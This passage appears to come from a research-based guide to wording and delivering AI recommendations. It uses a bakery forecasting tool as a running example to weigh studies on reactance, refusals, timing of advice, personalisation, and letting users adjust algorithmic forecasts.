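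A later review, *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023), is much less encouraging. It combined 52 experiments covering 19,528 people, and one of the reviewers was Pascual, who had helped to introduce the technique. Overall, the added words increased compliance by 0.44 standard deviations. But the reviewers judged only seven studies to have a low risk of bias, and in those the effect was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. These seven studies are therefore compatible with a moderate increase in compliance, no change, or a slight drop.

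The reviewers also estimated that 6% of all the studies conducted, including unpublished ones, would find a statistically significant effect. If the technique did nothing, chance alone would produce about 5%. This suggests that the published successes are a selection that makes the technique look more effective than it is, although it does not prove that the technique never works.

Most of this evidence also comes from settings unlike software. The effect was stronger when people met face to face, where refusing can be embarrassing and a reminder of one's freedom may come as a relief. A manager doesn't face that embarrassment when rejecting a forecast. Someone who asks for bus fare also wants a favour, whereas a recommendation is meant to benefit the person who receives it. *Polite But Boring?* cites one direct comparison, in which Carpenter and Pascual found that the postscript seemed less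 threatening and led to more compliance than either a direct or a polite request.

A better reason to include the words is that they show people who makes the decision. *Power Distance and Psychological Safety in LLM Counseling* studied how advice from language models affects self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do what is needed. It recommends that the system offer options, ask about preferences and make clear that the user is responsible for choosing, rather than present advice as mandatory or already settled. Reassuring language helped too, but could not fully make up for an adviser that placed itself above the user.

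The wording must also be true. If the software told managers that the decision was theirs but reported everyone who departed from the forecast to head office, the message would lower the perceived threat to their freedom without reducing the actual pressure. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* raises a related worry about AI that restricts people's choices without their noticing. Reactance normally alerts people to a restriction, but they can't react against one they haven't noticed. In that situation, a low score on a reactance questionnaire would be a sign that the restriction had gone undetected.

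### Giving reasons

The facts in a message appear to matter more than its tone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises large experiments on political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI's persuasiveness depended mainly on how much factual information its answers contained. Using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. In experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, AI agents also persuaded people by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

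In *Knowledge is power?*, Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues found weaker evidence in the same direction when chatbots gave everyday advice. Their 113 participants divided a fixed resource between three options, such as six hours of exercise between cardio, strength and flexibility training. A chatbot then argued for the option that had received the least. Giving the chatbot detailed information about the options or the user partly improved its persuasiveness through people's attitudes to the chatbot and its messages. Telling it to be outgoing, conscientious, and assertive but respectful had no significant effect, though with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

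For the bakery, this suggests working on a short reason, such as "Thursday sales have averaged 78 loaves this month", before testing different polite phrasings. The manager can check that figure, so it helps them judge the forecast as well as accept it. But factual detail can also persuade people to accept a wrong recommendation, and a long list of figures that nobody has time to verify would only make the forecast look well supported.

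### Robots, chatbots and human advisers

Designers can also give advice a face or a voice, but experiments have produced mixed results on whether this makes commands easier to accept. In a study by Roubroeks and colleagues, people read advice on saving energy with a washing machine, either as text alone or alongside a picture or short film of a robot. Adding the robot increased reactance. *Polite But Boring?* notes that controlling language strengthened this effect, but also cites an experiment on dietary advice by Ghazali and colleagues, in which commands provoked more reactance as text than when they came from a robot with non-verbal cues.

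Ghazali's group did not find a consistent benefit either. *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018) compared a non-robotic artificial agent, a robot that spoke and blinked, and a robot that also moved its head, changed its expression and spoke with feeling. The results suggested that more social cues produced more reactance, especially among people who felt involved in the task.

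A friendly face might soften a command, but a lifelike speaker might also seem more like someone trying to get their way. Which effect is stronger could depend on how much people care about the decision, which would fit the 2018 results but doesn't fully explain the conflict. None of this supports adding an animated baker to make up for a bossy message, and rewriting the message is cheaper and less risky.

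People may also object to an AI adviser no matter how gentle its wording is. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to evaluate a planned conversation about a political issue they cared about. The researchers told participants that the purpose was either to inform or to persuade, and that the other party was either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

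People saw openly persuasive outreach as more threatening to their autonomy, less acceptable and less beneficial. It also lowered their trust in the organisation behind it and made them more inclined to avoid future campaign contact. Describing the speaker as AI had similar effects on all five outcomes in both countries. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch attribute the response to persuasion to reactance, and the response to AI to a judgement that a machine is the wrong speaker for political conversation. If they are right, softer wording could reduce the objection to persuasion but would do little about the objection to AI.

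These participants judged a hypothetical conversation, but AI can be highly persuasive in real ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* cites experiments in which AI persuaded people more effectively than political consultants did, and more effectively than humans who were paid to succeed. People can disapprove of AI persuasion in principle and still be persuaded by it, so a high acceptance rate is poor evidence that users approve of the system.

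The content of the advice can also matter more than its source. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports an experiment in which 1,502 American adults read fictional conversations where a person received health advice from a nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants trusted the human nurse more, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered most. This is a problem for a system whose most valuable recommendations are surprising, because those recommendations most need an explanation.

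Designers can fix some complaints about AI advisers by changing the wording. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, people trying to lose weight found AI messages more formulaic and less encouraging of their autonomy than messages from human coaches. They disliked the excessive exclamation marks and enthusiasm. Explaining where the advice comes from may also help. *Tweaking the Messages and Approaching the Glass Box* tested a chatbot that encouraged people with depressive symptoms to seek help. Among 374 participants, explaining that its algorithms drew heavily on human knowledge increased trust, which improved attitudes towards seeking help.

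Hiding the AI instead would be a mistake. It would deceive people, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom are moving towards compulsory disclosure in political communication.

### Wording a refusal

When an AI system refuses a request, it takes away an option, at least within that system, whereas advice leaves the user's options open. In Brehm's terms, a refusal is closer to eliminating a freedom than to threatening it, so adding "the choice is yours" would make no sense.

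Indirect phrasing seems less useful for refusing requests than for giving advice, although the evidence is thin and comes mainly from studies of people and robots. *Polite But Boring?* cites work by Johnson and colleagues in which words such as "may" and "could" made refusing a friend's request seem polite but did not necessarily stop the friend from asking again. It also cites Mott and colleagues, who found that people generally preferred robots to respond to inappropriate requests directly and formally rather than indirectly and informally.

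A plausible reason is that an indirect refusal leaves people unsure whether they have been refused. If the manager asks the bakery's software to order £900 of flour and it replies, "It might be worth considering a smaller order," the manager could spend ten minutes rephrasing the request before discovering that the software has a £500 limit. Schumpe and Leander cited research in which reactance was stronger just before a restriction than after it, so an answer that sounds negotiable could also prolong the irritation.

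A refusal can be clear without lecturing the user. One participant in *Polite But Boring?*, who had wanted to buy something, complained of getting an unrequested "lesson on spending". That chatbot was giving advice, but a lecture is likely to be at least as unwelcome with a refusal, because the user loses an option and is also told what to do. For the flour, the software could reply: "The owner has limited orders here to £500, so this order has not gone through. The owner can approve a larger one." The manager then knows what happened, who set the limit and what to do next. "I can't do that" would be shorter but misleading, because the software could place the order if the owner allowed it.

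A designer can compare refusals by measuring anger and perceived threat to freedom, as with advice, and by counting how often people repeat the same request. Few repeats could mean that the refusal was clear or that people gave up on the system, so the designer may also want to check whether people then used the alternative.

### One recommendation in four wordings

Words such as "might" and "perhaps" are ambiguous because they can soften an instruction, as in "you might bake 80 loaves", or express doubt about a forecast, as in "you might sell 80 loaves". People make allowances for this ambiguity with each other, and *Polite But Boring?* gives the example of someone who begins "I'm probably wrong but" while feeling fairly sure of being right. Users have no good way to tell whether an AI's "probably" is a courtesy or an estimate. It is safer to use such words only to express uncertainty in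 the evidence, and to acknowledge the user's choice separately.

Suppose the bakery's forecast for tomorrow is 80 loaves, and that on eight of the last ten Thursdays sales came within 10 loaves of the forecast. The software could present the recommendation in any of these ways:

| Wording | What it changes | Does it hide the strength of the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| "You must bake 80 loaves tomorrow." | Gives an order and leaves no room for choice. | Yes. The forecast sounds certain, and the manager can't see how often it has been wrong. |
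| "Perhaps you might consider baking around 80 loaves?" | Replaces the order with an indirect suggestion. | Yes. The forecast sounds weaker than it is. |
| "Bake 80 loaves tomorrow. But you are free to choose another number." | Keeps the order and adds a reminder of the manager's freedom. | Yes. The manager learns that they can refuse, but not when refusing would be sensible. |
| "The forecast for tomorrow is 80 loaves. On eight of the last ten Thursdays, sales were within 10 loaves of the forecast. You decide how many to bake." | Removes the order, acknowledges the choice and gives the forecast's record. | No. The manager can see both how good the forecast has been and how often it missed. |

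The fourth wording may not win the most acceptance. A manager who reads that the forecast missed on two Thursdays out of ten might follow it less often than one who receives a polite suggestion with no record attached. The advice in *Polite But Boring?* was always correct by design, so its results can't show whether politeness would also make people accept bad advice more readily. The forecast's record gives the manager some basis for telling good advice from bad. If tomorrow is the street festival, they know the figure is based on ordinary Thursdays and have a good reason to bake more.

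## Deciding when to offer advice and how personal to make it

A manager who has already decided to bake 120 loaves may object to a forecast of 80, however politely the software presents it. If the same forecast had arrived an hour earlier, before the manager had a number in mind, it would not have contradicted the manager's plan. Timing also determines how many recommendations people must weigh in a day, and personal details can make each one seem more useful or more intrusive.

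### Advice that contradicts a first impression

Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, ran four experiments with University of Pennsylvania students. In the first, 130 students compared four granola bar recipes. Recipe C scored 9 out of 10 for taste and had 220 calories, so it was clearly better than recipe B, which scored 8 and had 365. Recipe A scored only 7.5 for taste but had just 125 calories, and it was clearly better than recipe D. A and C were both sensible choices, and 124 of the 130 students picked one of them.

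Before choosing, each student read an unsolicited recommendation strongly for or against either B or C. It came from *Health and Fitness* magazine or from a shopper who had joined a taste test at a mall.

| Recommendation | Chose C after the magazine's advice | Chose C after the shopper's advice |
|---|---|---|
| For C | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Against C | 92.9% | 58.8% |
| For B | 86.7% | 61.1% |
| Against B | 70.6% | 68.8% |

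More students chose C after the magazine criticised it than after it praised it. The shopper's opinion made no reliable difference, so the mere mention of C can't explain the result. Students who read the magazine's criticism of C were also less satisfied with the experience of choosing than those who read its praise (4.74 against 8.78 out of 10), and they found the choice harder. But every student received some recommendation, so we don't know how many would have chosen C without one. Each group also had only about 16 students.

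The second experiment tested whether people would defend a choice only if it was real. All 90 students read the magazine's view of C. Some expected to receive the bar they had chosen if they were drawn at random. The others expected a bar picked by chance. When the magazine criticized C, 95.0% of the students with a real choice picked it, compared with 44.4% of the others. When it praised C, the two groups did not differ reliably. This fits Brehm's condition that people must have a freedom before they can react to losing it. The students who defied the magazine were also unusually confident that they had chosen correctly.

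In the last two experiments, Fitzsimons and Lehmann measured trait reactance with the Hong scale and divided students into high and low scorers. In the third experiment, 79.3% of high scorers and 35.7% of low scorers chose recipe C after reading criticism of it. In the fourth, which used small cars and *Car and Driver* magazine, 92.0% of high scorers and about 52% of low scorers chose the criticised car. High and low scorers responded similarly to praise. However, the students answered the trait questions after choosing, so irritation with the magazine may have raised some of their scores.

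These opposite responses can cancel out. In the third experiment, 58% of all students, high and low scorers combined, chose C after praise and 58% chose it after criticism. A designer who compared only those totals would conclude that the magazine had no influence, although it had apparently pushed some students away from C and others towards it.

The experiments provide less evidence about people who reject good advice, because the magazine recommended a plainly worse bar or attacked a good one, so a student who ignored it was usually choosing well. Fitzsimons and Lehmann also inferred the students' first impressions from the products instead of asking about them, and they never measured whether students felt angry or felt their freedom was threatened after the recommendation. People may also respond differently to advice from AI than to advice from a magazine.

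Later work supports the theory more than it supports this result. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues tested advice between people but did not repeat the choice between products. A stronger replication would record people's preferences first, include a group that receives no advice, and recruit several hundred people for each comparison.

Fitzsimons and Lehmann suggest that a retailer may sometimes do better to keep quiet, even when a customer is about to choose badly. That might be reasonable for granola bars, but if the bakery's software kept quiet, the bakery would throw away bread. They also suggest drawing attention to the facts behind a recommendation, but warn that people may respond by deciding those facts matter less. If a manager enters 120 loaves, the software could show that the office next door is closed tomorrow and leave the manager to reconsider the number.

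Whether people asked for the advice also matters. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* surveyed some people about advice they had recently received and gave others an imaginary situation. People rated unsolicited advice as less useful than advice they had requested, and were less likely to follow it. The research distinguished asking for advice from wanting it, and people responded better when they wanted it. A manager who hasn't pressed the "help" button may therefore still welcome help.

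### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), developers mostly optimise AI systems to answer every time, even when the answer is unlikely to be correct. A system that abstains, or sometimes declines to advise, can avoid some of these mistakes. The researchers asked whether abstaining also changes how people treat the advice they do receive.

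Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, read the AI's message and could then change their answer. One group received advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers picked those two at random, so this group did not receive better advice than the first. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

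The effect of abstention depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the 30% who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance was 38.2% with constant advice and 53.3% when the AI had sometimes abstained. Among everyone else, it was 73.4% with constant advice and 68.1% with some abstention. That second difference was too small to be statistically reliable, but the difference in effect between the two groups was reliable. People's actual accuracy before seeing the advice did not predict how they responded to abstention, so their response seems to have depended on their belief in their own skill.

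The self-rated experts may also have made better decisions. Switching from one of the two good options to the other gained them nothing. The increase in acceptance was larger among self-rated experts whose first answer was poor, although it fell just short of statistical significance in that group. In an exploratory analysis, abstention improved their final accuracy relative to other users'. But the AI never recommended a bad option, so the experiment can't show whether self-rated experts would also have accepted more bad advice.

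Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to mental effort. A person who is confident in an answer tires of having to reconcile it with each recommendation. Self-rated experts reported an average effort of 2.64 on a five-point scale with constant advice and 2.14 with abstention, while other users reported 2.81 in both groups. Changes in acceptance over time also fit this explanation. Among self-rated experts whose first answer was poor, acceptance under constant advice fell from 56.7% early in the session to 41.4% later. In the abstention group it rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. Abstaining seems to have helped more by preventing a decline than by increasing acceptance.

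Lower effort probably explains only part of the experts' higher acceptance. The researchers estimated that it accounted for about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points. Abstention had almost no remaining effect once their model included effort, but that result averages experts with other users, who responded in the opposite direction. It could therefore be near zero even if most of the experts' increase had another cause. Participants also rated their effort after finishing the task, so the ratings can't establish whether lower effort came before higher acceptance.

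People can tire of advice without feeling pressured by it. A manager can welcome the software's messages and still stop reading them carefully by the afternoon. Experts who received constant advice also met more disagreement from the AI, so Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether reactance could explain their result. Experts who had met more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later, and the decline in acceptance was, if anything, larger among those who had met less. These tests counted disagreements and did not measure threat or anger, so they weaken the reactance explanation without ruling it out.

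The two causes need different remedies. Gentler wording can make a recommendation less threatening, but the manager still has to compare it with their own estimate. Sending fewer recommendations reduces that work, though it may leave a new manager without help they were counting on. A designer could let each user choose how often the software advises, or have it stay silent when its forecast would barely change the usual order. If the software tells users it is silent because it advises only when it can help, that has to be true. The experiment withheld advice at random to isolate people's reactions, but random silence would be a poor rule for a real product.

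### Using what the system knows about the person

Personalisation might make advice more relevant but might also make people feel watched. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no personal information and started afresh each day. A second group's chatbot had a summary of a long questionnaire about the person's life, values and habits, and a third group's had summaries of the earlier conversations. After each session, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today" on a seven-point scale.

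After the first session, willingness to act on the advice was 0.39 points lower in the questionnaire group than in the group without personalisation, and 0.34 points lower in the memory group. Willingness then rose in all three groups, about 0.05 points a day faster in the questionnaire group than in the group without personalisation. At that rate, the gap between those two groups would have shrunk to about 0.19 points by the fifth day. The memory group's gap did not shrink reliably.

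Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the early reluctance may have been reactance, because a chatbot that seems to know someone before building any rapport could feel intrusive. They did not measure freedom threat or reactance, and the explanation is doubtful because the memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on the first day, and so had no information about participants. It had only the same instructions to personalise as the questionnaire group's chatbot, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may explain the first-day difference. Participants in the personalised groups also rated the chatbot's behaviour as no less appropriate than other participants did.

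Their stated reluctance did not carry over into a task at the end of the study. Participants had to list uses for a paperclip and could borrow suggestions from an AI, some of which were physically impossible. Neither personalised group accepted more impossible suggestions than the group without personalisation. The memory group accepted more of the plausible ones, by about half a suggestion, but this finding was exploratory. Borrowing ideas for a paperclip is also very different from taking advice about a marriage.

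Another experiment found that personal details can make an argument more effective. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking assigned in advance. The experiment separately varied whether the AI framed its arguments around a participant's circumstances and values, and whether it matched its manner of speaking to their personality. The recommendation and the evidence behind it stayed the same.

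Fitting the arguments to the person raised the share of participants who reconsidered their rankings from 35.0% to 59.2%, and moved participants' rankings closer to the AI's. Matching the AI's manner to the person's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings. Neither kind of personalisation detectably changed how correct, trustworthy or likeable participants rated the AI. Participants noticed the personalisation and felt more influenced when the arguments were fitted to them, but they still changed their rankings.

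The two studies are compatible because Akbulut and colleagues asked people what they would do about their relationships, whereas Rahman and colleagues recorded what people did in a task where their values could bear directly on the choice. A cautious investor has a reason to care about a company's risks, so an argument about those risks may be more useful than a general one. But the researchers chose the stocks so that several rankings were reasonable, which means that people who moved towards the AI's ranking accepted its advice without clearly making a better decision. A company that wanted to sell one of the stocks could use the same method.

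A designer could start by using only details that are clearly relevant to the decision, and by showing people which ones the system used. At the bakery, these would include the shop's sales but not the manager's age. Rahman and colleagues also recommend letting users control the personalisation and showing them the AI's goals. They advise tracking changes in decisions as well as ratings, because the ratings in their experiment barely showed that people were changing their minds.

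### Telling people what they will do

Some personalised systems predict the user's own choice. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, studied this with the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. Their 754 participants in the United Kingdom and the United States each had 200 points, worth £2. An AI trained on roughly 15,700 earlier decisions used facts such as age, education and number of siblings to predict whether a participant would give 0 to 50 points, 51 to 100, or 101 to 200. In tests on earlier data, it picked the right range about 62% of the time.

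One group saw no prediction, and another saw the AI's prediction before deciding. In a third group, a human overseer decided whether participants saw it. The three overseers came from an earlier survey, used AI tools regularly and had tried this one. Two approved the tool and the third did not. Participants assigned to the third read that the expert had not found the tool helpful and had decided they would not receive a prediction.

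Gorny and colleagues expected predictions to push people outside the predicted range, as reactance would suggest. They measured how far each gift fell above or below that range, counting gifts inside it as zero. Gifts fell an average of 2.9 percentage points below the range without a prediction and 4.3 points below with a prediction directly from the AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

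Seeing the predictions appeared to reduce how much people gave. Participants who saw no prediction gave 35.8% of their points on average, while those who saw the AI's prediction gave 31.5%. Among people who stayed inside their predicted range, gifts averaged 46.8% without seeing a prediction and about 5.4 percentage points less after seeing one. This second comparison needs caution because it selects people by what they did after the prediction, so the two groups who stayed in range may differ in other ways.

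It isn't clear why a threatened sense of freedom would make people less generous. Someone who wants to prove a prediction wrong could give either more or less, though giving less lets them keep more money. The prediction may also have suggested what other people usually give, but Gorny and colleagues found no reliable differences between groups in what participants thought others would give or considered appropriate.

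Participants who learned that the overseer had withheld the prediction gave 6.9 percentage points less than their predicted range, the largest deviation in the experiment. The difference from the group that saw no prediction was significant in one standard test (p = 0.025) but not in another (p = 0.112), and it was also significant when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. They suggest that people felt unkindly treated and were unkind to others in turn. When the overseer had approved the tool, participants behaved much like those who received the prediction directly, so a human's approval did not noticeably soften the reaction.

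The explanation people get for missing advice may affect how they respond. In the abstention experiment, people read that the AI would advise when it could help, and self-rated experts later accepted more advice. In the dictator game, people heard about a tool and then learned that someone had decided they would not get its result. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a designer has good reason to explain missing advice without suggesting that someone is withholding it.

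The clearest sign of reactance came from a later analysis of the 346 participants whose trait reactance was above their group's median. Among them, a prediction directly from the AI moved gifts a further 3.6 percentage points below the predicted range, a significant change. Participants with lower scores showed no significant effect. As in Fitzsimons and Lehmann's studies, people answered the trait questions after making their decision. Gorny and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, so it would need repeating before a designer relied on it to sort users.

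The experiment also tested predictions of people's behaviour rather than recommendations, and there was no correct amount to give. The findings bear most directly on messages such as "You will probably bake too much again tomorrow." The software could avoid the problem with a message such as "On the last four Thursdays you baked 120 loaves and sold about 80," which gives the manager the information they need without predicting what they will do.

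### On request, at set moments or at any time

A system that advises only on request avoids most unwanted advice and suits people who are tired of weighing recommendations. But the people who most need advice may not ask for it. A manager who is sure that 120 loaves is right has no reason to ask. Similarly, the students in Dzindolet and colleagues' study kept trusting themselves over an aid that performed better than they did.

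People can expect advice that comes at a set time. The bakery's software might show its forecast at four o'clock each afternoon, when the manager opens the order form. If the forecast appears before the manager has settled on a number, it can't contradict a first impression. Fitzsimons and Lehmann thought that advice at this stage might feel less intrusive, but they did not test this.

If advice comes early, a manager who sees "80" may never form an independent estimate and may follow a bad forecast, as students tended to do when the soldier-spotting aid showed its answer first. Asking for the manager's estimate first would protect their own judgement and reveal when they have information the software lacks, such as the date of the street festival. But it would bring back the conflict between the advice and a decision the manager has already made. Early advice is easier to justify when the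 system is reliable and its mistakes do little harm. Where the user often has important information that the system lacks, it is probably worth asking for their estimate first, even if this causes some extra resistance.

Advice that can arrive at any time carries the greatest risk of rejection. An assistant that interrupts is likely to offer uninvited advice after the person has formed a plan, giving them one more thing to evaluate. Frequent alerts have caused similar problems in hospitals. The experiments by Fitzsimons and Lehmann and by Wolczynski and colleagues delivered advice at a fixed point in a task. They therefore leave out the effect of breaking someone's concentration and may understate how unwelcome an interruption would be.

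Interruptions still make sense when waiting would make the advice useless. If the manager types 1,200 loaves instead of 120, the software should show a warning before the order goes through, but it shouldn't do so for 125. A simple rule is to interrupt only when the likely harm from the mistake clearly outweighs the disruption to the user, and to save all other advice for the next scheduled time.

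For the bakery, the evidence favours showing one forecast a day at a fixed time, with a button for more detail, and interrupting only when an order looks like a serious mistake. Experienced managers could choose to see the forecast only when it differs from their usual order by more than, say, 20 loaves, while new managers could keep seeing it every day. The designer would then need to compare how much bread is wasted and how often shelves sell out under each setting.

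## Deciding how far users can change the AI's answer

When the bakery's software forecasts sales of 80 loaves, the manager may want to bake 85. The designer could make the forecast final for anyone who chooses to use the software, let managers change it a little, or let them replace it with any number. Several experiments have found that even a little of this outcome control makes people much more willing to use an algorithm. But people often make good forecasts worse when they change them, so the designer has to work out whether having more managers use the software makes up for the lost accuracy.

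### Small changes to a forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, looked for a way to keep people using a model they know makes mistakes. In their first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how real American high-school students had scored on a maths test. The predictions were percentiles, so 70 meant a student had done better than about 70% of the others. Participants saw nine facts about each student and learned that a statistical model using the same facts missed by 17.5 points on average. More accurate predictions earned a larger bonus, up to $5.

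Three groups chose in advance whether to use the model for all 20 students or rely entirely on themselves. When people could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it. That rose to 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 points, and to 73% when they could change half of the forecasts by any amount. Both groups with some control had smaller errors and larger bonuses than the group without it. They were no better at forecasting themselves, but more of them used the model.

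A fourth group saw the model's forecast for every student and could depart from it as far as they liked. Their answers differed from the model's by 8.2 points on average, and nobody had an average error above 28 points. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people who saw a forecast first used it as a starting point. Many real systems also show users each recommendation before they decide what to do with it. The other groups' all-or-nothing choice is more like deciding whether to install the software.

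The second study, with 816 people online, tested how small the permitted change could be. When participants could not adjust the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. When they could, 71% chose it with a limit of 10 points, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. Lowering the limit from 10 points to 2 made no detectable difference to how many people chose the model. Those who chose it changed its forecasts by less than the limit on average, by 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 points respectively.

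Each participant saw only one limit, so the result doesn't show that people find 2 points as good as 10. Someone choosing between them might well prefer 10. Dietvorst and colleagues also point out that they tested no limit below 2 points or above 10, and that a limit of 1 might have put people off.

In both of these studies, people decided before they had used the model. The third study, with 818 people, tested whether the benefit would last once they had used it. For a first round of ten forecasts, the researchers assigned half the participants to use the model's forecasts unchanged. A quarter could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, and a quarter could change it by any amount. People who could make changes were more satisfied with the process, and those with the 10-point limit were about as satisfied as those with no limit. They were only slightly more confident that the process had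 worked well, and that difference was not statistically significant.

Everyone then learned how far off the first ten forecasts had been and chose a method for a second round. Of the people who had been able to make changes, 30% chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12% of those who had to use a fixed model. Having some control at first may have made people more willing to give it up later. But people with the fixed model had made no forecasts of their own, so they never found out how badly they would have done. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the difference.

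In the second round, the average error was 17.9 points for people who adjusted the model's estimates by up to ten points, 18.2 for those who used them unchanged, 20.3 for those who changed them freely, and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. People chose these methods themselves, so skill may explain some of the gaps. However, the researchers had randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or unlimited changes. The groups offered limited changes still did better when everyone was counted, whatever method they chose.

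### Changing the answer or changing the method

Other teams have found similar effects on different tasks. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen and colleagues had 280 people predict how many bikes customers would hire in a given hour, with help from a model whose predictions were off by about 80 bikes on average. The share of people who used the model rose from 51.1% when they had to accept or reject it unchanged to 73.9% when they could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes.

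Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants graphs of how the model used the weather and the time of day. Of those who saw the graphs, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a slight benefit. Participants may also not have studied the graphs, because they saw them before they knew they would have to decide whether to use the model. Even so, the result gives designers little reason to expect that an explanation can substitute for the ability to make changes.

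The average error was 128 bikes when people could not change the model's predictions, 110 when they could change them by up to 50, and 100 when everyone saw the predictions and could change them freely. The gap between the last two figures could easily be due to chance. Most people made the model's predictions worse, but 68 participants beat it. Of those, 67 had seen its predictions, so some people can evidently improve on a forecast they can see.

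Process control, such as choosing the AI's inputs, appeals to designers because it doesn't let users edit the finished forecast. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021) compared it with outcome control, which does. In the experiment, 157 students at a German university forecast the price of an imaginary share over ten rounds, either on their own or with a forecasting computer. Some students could not influence the computer. Others could change each of its forecasts by up to €5, for a share worth about €100. The rest could choose once, from four levels, how much weight the computer gave to investors' mood.

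In the experiment by Gubaydullina and colleagues, 44% of students chose the computer when they had no influence, 69% when they could change its forecasts (outcome control) and 58% when they could choose the weight (process control). Only the rise from 44% to 69% was statistically significant. The experiment doesn't establish that outcome control works better than process control, though the researchers may be right to conclude that people want the final say over the result. Chance could easily produce the gap between 36 of 52 students with outcome control and 31 of 53 with process control. The instructions also told students that investors' mood had only a medium influence on the price, which may have made choosing the weight seem unimportant.

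| Experiment | Used a fixed model | Used a model whose answers they could change | Used a model whose method they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first study | 32% | 73–76% | Not tested |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second study | 47% | 68–71% | Not tested |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 51% | 74% | Not tested |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | 44% | 69% | 58% |

The first study found an increase of more than 40 percentage points, but the other experiments found increases of 21 to 25 points, and even those may be overestimates. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, repeated the test of outcome control on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites where people do paid tasks. They only partly confirmed the earlier findings and pointed out problems in reproducing them.

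Cheng and Chouldechova also tested two forms of process control. Letting people choose the training algorithm, the procedure that builds the model from data, reduced their aversion to using the model, but letting them change the inputs did not. Combining process control with outcome control, which lets people change the answer, was no more effective than either alone. A designer who already offers outcome control may therefore gain little acceptance by adding process control.

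Settings could still help in other ways. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a review of forecasting software, reports that choosing the model and its settings can make people more satisfied and less inclined to change the forecasts afterwards. People often avoid the worst model, even if they don't always pick the best. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people worked with AI partners to deliver dishes in a game. They mostly preferred a partner whose behaviour they could control to one with fixed or hidden settings, and judged it more predictable and effective. Because they were choosing between AI partners, the experiment doesn't show that settings would persuade someone who would rather work alone to use an AI.

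The students in the share-price experiment had no private knowledge of investors' mood, so they had little basis for choosing one weight over another. A box where the bakery's manager could enter local events, such as the street festival, would be more obviously useful.

### Weighing adoption against accuracy

A simple calculation shows how letting people damage a forecast can still reduce error overall. Suppose that a model misses by 17.5 points on average and that people's own forecasts miss by 25, an assumed figure close to the 24.5 in Dietvorst and colleagues' third study. Suppose also that people who can adjust the model add 1 point to its error. If the model is fixed and 32% of people use it, the average error across everyone is:

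0.32 × 17.5 + 0.68 × 25 = 22.6

If people can adjust the model and 76% use it, the average error is:

0.76 × 18.5 + 0.24 × 25 ≈ 20.1

Allowing changes makes the model's forecasts slightly worse, but it also persuades another 44 people in every 100 to stop relying on themselves. Each of them would have saved 7.5 points by using the model unchanged. The damage from adjustment, however, affects all 76 users, including the 32 who would have accepted a fixed model anyway. The two effects cancel out when:

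damage = (extra adoption × accuracy gap) / adoption with control = (0.44 × 7.5) / 0.76 ≈ 4.3

In this example, allowing changes is the better choice until they add about 4.3 points to the model's error. This break-even point is lower with more typical adoption figures. It is about 2.5 points if adoption rises from 47% to 71%, as in the second study, and only 0.4 if 90% of users already accept a fixed forecast and control would raise that to 95%. A designer therefore needs to know how many people refuse the fixed version before deciding to allow changes.

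The calculation has a selection problem. It treats everyone who refuses the model as an average forecaster, but people who agree to use it only when they can adjust it may be unusually good at the task. If their own forecasts missed by 20 points instead of 25, persuading them to use the model would reduce error much less, and the break-even point would fall from 4.3 to about 1.4. The damage is also uncertain, because people who choose an adjustable model may use it better or worse than those who turn it down would.

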